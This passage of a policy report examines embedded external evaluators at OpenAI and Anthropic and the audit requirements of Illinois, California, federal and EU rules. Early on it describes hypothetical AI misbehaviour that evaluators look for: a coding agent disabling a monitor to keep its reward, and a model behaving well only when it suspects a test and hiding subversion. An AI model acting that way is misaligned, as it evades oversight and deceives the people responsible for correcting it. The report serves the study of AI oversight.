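2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward in training when its program passes a set of tests. If it sometimes switches off a monitor that slows it down and still gets the reward, training reinforces disabling monitors. Apollo can look for such cases because it will see the relevant code and datasets and the records of training runs, including rewards and the model's reasoning.

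The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If Apollo found no subversion in 100,000 records of internal use, the result would be reassuring only if the monitors would have detected it. A model that recognises tests could also appear to satisfy the second claim by behaving well whenever it suspects one. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* treats this as a reason to give external evaluators deeper access, and the pilot provides some of it by letting Apollo query versions of a model saved partway through training. If subversive behaviour appeared at one stage and vanished once the model became good at recognising tests, Apollo would have reason to suspect that the model was hiding it.

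Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, so readers could see a conclusion without the evidence another expert would need to check it.

METR and OpenAI plan two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will be able to query versions of the model from that run and read records of its behaviour and of what the monitors flagged. The second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring again. OpenAI describes these plans more tentatively than those for Apollo. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, it "intends" to conduct both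 assessments and has only "preliminarily agreed" to the second.

Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, looking for gaps and possible improvements. Labs rely on such tests to decide whether a model is fit to use. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training and publish some of what it learns.

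| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR has roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions. SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report. | Each evaluator gets selected models, records and systems for an agreed task. |
| Duration | No fixed length reported for METR | Four months for Apollo |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but first-tier evaluators do. | Apollo will publish two reports. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
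| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can question redactions in public | Confidential information, including evidence. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. |
| Staff conversations | METR has called for private interviews, but no report says whether Anthropic agreed. | Apollo may speak to approved staff, with limits on what it can publish from these conversations. |
| Funding | METR takes no payment for assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture. | METR takes no payment. Apollo normally charges market rates, but no fee has been reported. |

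### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because it has credible partners, addresses valuable questions and was started voluntarily. But he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to OpenAI keeping it.

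Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme in a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio. She wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use, chosen because they matter most to the safety claims under review. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Some limit on scope makes sense, because six people can't examine all of OpenAI in four months. Agreeing on the claims in advance also makes it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the answer. But if an Apollo researcher noticed signs that a model outside the agreement was deceiving its users, they would need OpenAI's permission to investigate. An OpenAI employee could at least ask a colleague or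 search the company's Slack messages, which Sydney Von Arx says no assessor can read. By that comparison, Apollo's access is not employee-like, even if parts of it are deep.

Evaluators whose scope is restricted can miss serious problems, as a case from banking shows. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office. Around 100 federal examiners worked inside the bank at the time, but regulators had placed none of them in that office.

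Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Evaluators that study different things need different access; Transluce, for example, has little need for the tools that Goodfire uses. But terms on publication and retaliation have little to do with what an evaluator studies. If OpenAI gave all four evaluators the same minimum rights to publish and the same minimum protection from retaliation, it would be less able to favour the most accommodating one.

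### Conversations with lab staff

Conversations with staff are among the most useful things an embedded evaluator can get, because staff know about things the lab's documents leave out, such as a warning that nobody recorded or a test that a team dropped to meet a deadline. These conversations are also among the hardest things for a lab to control.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, and that it had dismissed nobody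 for raising safety concerns.

All three dispute this account and call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

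OpenAI's statements are consistent with either a serious leak or a minor breach that it used as an excuse to dismiss the researchers. It has not published evidence that would show which happened, and it may have legal reasons for not doing so. The researchers know only what OpenAI told them, and they have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal.

The dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, whichever account is right. An OpenAI engineer deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but not what they did wrong. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, keep its promise to embed evaluators, and preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed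 with their recommendations. Mowshowitz treats clear rules for staff as an early test of whether OpenAI means it.

Anyone on Apollo's list of approved employees can show that they had permission to talk, which is more protection than Korbak seems to have had. Apollo can suggest people to add, but staff who are not on the list have no such protection.

Apollo needs independent proof or OpenAI's attestation before it publishes what staff tell it. This rule is easiest to apply when there are records. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weekends in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs were missing, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

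This rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember, and because a formal statement that OpenAI can be held to is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But it works badly for matters that leave no record. If four engineers said their manager had discouraged them from reporting problems, there would be no log to confirm it, and OpenAI would be unlikely to attest to it. Asking OpenAI to do so could also reveal who had complained.

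Apollo and OpenAI could agree on an exception for such cases. If at least three employees independently gave the same account, Apollo could publish it, attribute it to unnamed staff, and include OpenAI's reply. OpenAI could also promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly. The researchers' open letter on evaluators, which now has more than 200 signatures, also calls for protection from retaliation, but protecting only evaluators would do little for the employees who talk to them.

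### Apollo's own principles

Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September, less than seven weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot. It describes them as a framework centred on assessments that test specific claims and report the results publicly. In posts that week, it called for deep, persistent access equivalent to an employee's.

The choice of claims to test is a strength of the pilot. Apollo had already written on 1 October that every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) must establish four claims about scheming, and it will now test four claims at OpenAI. These are probably the same four. If so, OpenAI made a real concession by letting an evaluator define the questions the company would have to answer.

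It is weaker on public reporting. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove much of the evidence. The reports will also take months. Apollo gave no start date, and four months from the announcement would be mid-March 2027. Until the reports appear, the main public result of embedded work at OpenAI is METR and Redwood's short summary of the summer trial.

Apollo accepted much less access than it had asked for. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo wants all relevant data, logs and documents, even if a developer tries to hide unfavourable information. In the pilot, OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, though UA.News reports that the company agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo usually can't tell why it hasn't seen a document, or even that the document exists, so it has to trust OpenAI to keep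 to that agreement. A neutral person with full access could check a sample of the withheld material.

Access for four months isn't persistent either. OpenAI could change its training methods in the fifth month, and Apollo's first claim would then need testing again.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the access Apollo wants and gives the lab less control over publication. Whether that access is persistent depends on how long the agreement lasts.

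Apollo has called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Accepting it was probably sensible, since Apollo could hardly have forced OpenAI to offer more and will learn a lot in four months. But OpenAI, or another lab, may treat the terms of a first pilot as the norm. Apollo can guard against this by stating in each report which of its principles the arrangement did not meet.

### Coming to share the lab's view

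An evaluator with no financial interest in a lab may still come to think like the people who work there. After months of lunches with the engineers, the evaluator may see a gap in the monitoring that once looked alarming as an understandable compromise. Sometimes the engineers will be right and the evaluator will have learned something, but it is hard, especially for the evaluator, to tell whether a change of mind came from learning or from sympathy.

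Bank supervisors have also had a problem with capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. If capture can happen that fast, Apollo's four months are long enough to be a concern.

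No comparable study of AI evaluators exists, and their early record is mixed. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of these edits may have made the report more accurate. But an outlook shared with OpenAI would also show first in emphasis and tone, and the evaluators had spent only six days there.

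As one protection, the team can write down, before it enters the lab, what evidence would lead it to each possible conclusion. A colleague who has never worked at the lab can then compare the draft report with those criteria and ask the team to justify every departure. The lab would have to let this colleague see the confidential evidence, so the evaluator should ask for that clearance in the original agreement.

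Bank regulators also rotate examiners, typically moving the head of a team at a large bank after about five years. For a year after leaving a regulator, a senior examiner cannot work for a bank they recently examined. Rotation is disruptive because new people need time to learn the lab's systems. A six-person team could limit this by replacing two members every four months. Nobody would then stay longer than a year, and four of the six would always have at least four months' experience.

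## What laws and standards require of an independent evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit embedded evaluators and can stop when the contracts end. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest labs to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the similar laws in California and New York do not require this.

Requiring labs by law to be audited gives evaluators more bargaining power. A lab that dislikes METR's terms can now do without METR. Once an audit is mandatory, a lab that rejects those terms has to find another qualified evaluator, and if only three organisations qualify, each can hold out for better terms. The law also defines who counts as independent, which was previously up to the lab. But if the definition is loose, dozens of firms may qualify, and the lab can pick the most accommodating.

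| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab use one? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 | No | Labs that sign the code must, with exceptions |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | No financial, business, employment or other tie likely to impair independence | No operational or management dependence, and freedom from the lab's control | No financial, operational or management dependence, and freedom from the lab's control |
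| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring frontier safety experts | A team with the necessary skills between them | Sufficient technical expertise | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right to access, but the report must list gaps | No right to access | Adequate access, information and time |
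| Payment | Allowed, but never tied to results | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rates, never tied to results | No financial dependence on the lab |
| Confidentiality | The lab may restrict notes, copying and removal | Left to the contract | Poor cybersecurity can cost an organisation its status | The evaluator needs security measures and must agree to protect secrets |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the lab has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and made the required disclosures about new models. The auditor also assesses the lab's internal controls but doesn't have to decide whether its models are safe, so a lab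 that promised little in its framework and kept those promises could pass.

An auditor can meet the competence test by contracting with safety experts, so an accounting firm could qualify without employing any. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

SB 315 entitles the auditor to materials, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. It doesn't mention interviewing staff or running models, and a lab could argue that "materials" covers neither. An auditor who needs either should put it in the contract.

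SB 315 requires the lab to publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so the lab cannot block the report or quietly drop it. The lab makes the redactions itself, but only for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and it must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no right under SB 315 to dispute a redaction publicly. The attorney general also receives a redacted copy.

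Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab that brings in $500 million a year, and the largest labs bring in many times more. The embarrassment of breaking the law would probably matter more to them than the fine.

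NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, called the audit requirement impossible to meet by 2028 because the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins raised a milder concern that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. NetChoice has a point about auditing standards, but labs have nearly 18 months from the law's signing to find auditors, and several organisations already review labs' risk reports. If qualified auditors are still scarce in 2028, they will be able to demand good terms, since the law makes no exception for a lab that can't find one. The state might also respond by tolerating weak audits.

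### California

California enacted two laws on evaluators in September 2026, and neither requires a lab to be audited. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a review of whether Anthropic follows its own safety framework, since California law requires large labs to follow theirs, but probably not a test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

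AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules of these texts. Auditors can't review a control or assessment that they designed or operated for the company. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit can't work on that audit until 12 months after leaving. Nobody working on an audit may discuss a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft on CalMatters would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the company until 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. To do these audits, METR and Apollo would need a cooling-off period for former lab staff, which their published rules lack.

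Accounting firms with a California permit count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. This probably won't let in many auditors with serious financial ties, because accountants' rules on shares and business relationships are strict. But the state's accountancy board, which has little experience of AI, would investigate complaints against them.

The final version of AB 1405 imposes no confidentiality duty, although an earlier draft did. It requires auditors to keep the evidence supporting their results for at least ten years. That conflicts with contracts such as Anthropic's standard supplier form, which requires contractors to return or destroy material. Before signing such a contract, an auditor should settle where the evidence will be kept.

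The second law creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for expert evaluators. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria by January 2028. The table lists what the agency must consider, so the final criteria could be stricter. The law expressly allows nonprofits and academic institutions to qualify. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence.

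Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. It may appeal to labs mainly because an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. Earlier drafts on CalMatters offered labs much stronger legal protection. One would have given a company a legal defence if its model was certified, and a later one would have presumed that the company had taken reasonable care. These protections would have given labs a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

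### The EU code

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral to managing risk throughout a model's life. The code is voluntary, but labs can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused.

Labs that sign the code agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, such as helping to make biological weapons. A lab can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption handles a shortage of evaluators more practically than Illinois does, but it also rewards a lab for not finding anyone. The code suggests a public call for applicants, which at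 least lets rejected evaluators object.

The code also bars a lab from storing or analysing an evaluator's queries and the model's answers without permission, so the lab can't train on secret test questions. After release, labs should give enough external evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a lab's report on its model should document the external evaluations. This report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the evaluator has no general right to publish its own.

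### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Evaluators preparing for the state laws may eventually face a federal system instead. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans from large frontier developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December.

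The bill would license competing verification organisations and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model and supports the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, told Saxena that the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws under federal control.

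In the meantime, there is only a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company could fail to appoint an auditor without breaking the law. The Accord probably can't replace the audit Illinois requires, because SB 315 accepts a federal substitute only if its audit requirements are at least roughly as strict.

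### Private standards

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. No lab has to accept it, but a small evaluator can cite it in negotiations to show that its demands are normal. It would have the most effect if all the members refused to work on worse terms, because a lab could not then avoid one member's conditions by hiring another.

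Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An AAL-1 audit, roughly the best of current practice, examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. An AAL-2 audit takes longer because it requires more non-public information, a wider look at the company and less reliance on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues see AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. AAL-3 requires deeper access over a longer period to reduce the remaining need for trust. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

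These levels could fill a gap in the Illinois law, which doesn't set a minimum length or depth for an audit. Two auditors could both report that a lab had complied, one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after six months inside the company. If each stated its assurance level, readers would know which report to trust more.

### Three organisations under these rules

The rules apply differently to a nonprofit funded by gifts, a PBC that sells monitoring software, and a large consultancy that has a joint business with the lab it would audit. These three examples resemble METR, Apollo Research and Accenture, respectively, but the results below depend only on the features described here.

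| | Gift-funded nonprofit | PBC with safety products | Large consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it can follow auditing standards | Yes, unless it or the lab owns part of the other; unclear if the lab is a customer | Unclear whether a joint business is a financial interest |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, but perhaps not for its own earlier assessments | Probably not for controls that use its product; otherwise depends on its sales to the lab | Probably not |
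| California SB 813 | Probably, though free tokens raise a question | Possibly, if it manages the conflict | Possibly, if it manages the conflict |
| EU code | Yes, if it could work without the lab's free tokens | No, if it depends on the lab's money | Probably, because the lab provides little of its income |

The nonprofit has no shares in the lab and takes no fees from it. Its donors may own shares, but SB 315 refers only to the interests of the auditor and the lab. Free tokens are harder to classify because they aren't a financial interest in the ordinary sense but could create operational dependence, which both SB 813 and the EU code prohibit. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, notes that METR used its OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation to run a model from the same family as the attackers. If METR could have used another company's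 model instead, the credits saved it money but didn't make it dependent on OpenAI.

AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work could cause more trouble. Suppose the nonprofit tests a lab's monitoring in May, and the lab cites the result as evidence that it follows its safety framework. In December the lab asks the nonprofit to audit its compliance. The nonprofit would be judging its own assessment, although it could argue that it did the May assessment for the public, not "for the auditee". Until the state clarifies this, an evaluator may have to choose between evaluating a lab and auditing it. Compliance audits also look more like ordinary commercial work than research does, so a nonprofit should consult a tax lawyer before taking them on.

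If the lab uses the PBC's monitoring software to catch misbehaving agents, AB 1405 probably prevents the PBC from auditing that monitoring. The PBC might argue that it designed the software for all its customers, but that defence fails if it also operates the monitor for the lab. SB 315 has no rule against auditing one's own work, and it doesn't say whether selling software to a lab gives the seller a financial interest in the lab. It explicitly allows audit fees, so being paid by the lab doesn't always create a prohibited interest, but other sales to the lab could.

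The consultancy's case shows why the choice between "interest" and "dependence" matters. Suppose the PBC earns $4 million a year from the lab, which is 40% of its revenue, while the consultancy earns $500 million a year from the joint business, which is 1% of its revenue. A test of dependence, as in the EU code, favours the consultancy even though it has 125 times as much money at stake. AB 1405 reaches a more sensible result because it covers any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, which surely includes a joint business that earns the consultancy $500 million a year.

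The rules are the same for nonprofits and PBCs. If a project has a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor's ties to the lab would usually count too when judging the project's independence.

### Auditors whom labs choose and pay

A lab that must be audited may look for the auditor who will cause it the least trouble. In Gujarat, environmental auditors became far more accurate after factories stopped choosing and paying them. All of these laws still let the lab choose and pay its auditor.

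Illinois bans payments that depend on results, but a lab that pays the agreed fee in full can probably still replace its auditor after a harsh report. The published report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods, which offers some protection because outsiders can see when a lab switches auditors. The law could also require the lab to explain the switch. Listed companies in the United States already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

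In California, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from its register. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them. But the audit report goes to the company and need not be published, so few outsiders would notice if an audit was too lenient. Under SB 813, the state can end an organisation's official status if conflicts of interest impair its independence, but a lab that prefers a friendlier auditor doesn't have to hire an organisation with that status.

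The EU has a better check on lenient evaluators because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A lab that chose a lenient evaluator would risk having the Commission find what the evaluator missed. How much this worries labs will depend on how often the Commission uses the power.

The FRONTIER Act would punish verifiers whose work proves wrong, which is a good incentive if mistakes are discovered early. But the clearest proof that an audit missed a catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself, so regulators would have to act on near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and on repeat audits of a sample of labs.

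Illinois could deal with the problem more directly by letting its agency choose the auditor from three qualified candidates proposed by the lab. The lab could still keep out firms it didn't trust with its secrets, but it couldn't guarantee the job to its favourite. So few organisations are qualified that some labs might struggle to find three candidates by 2028, so the state could start by requiring two.
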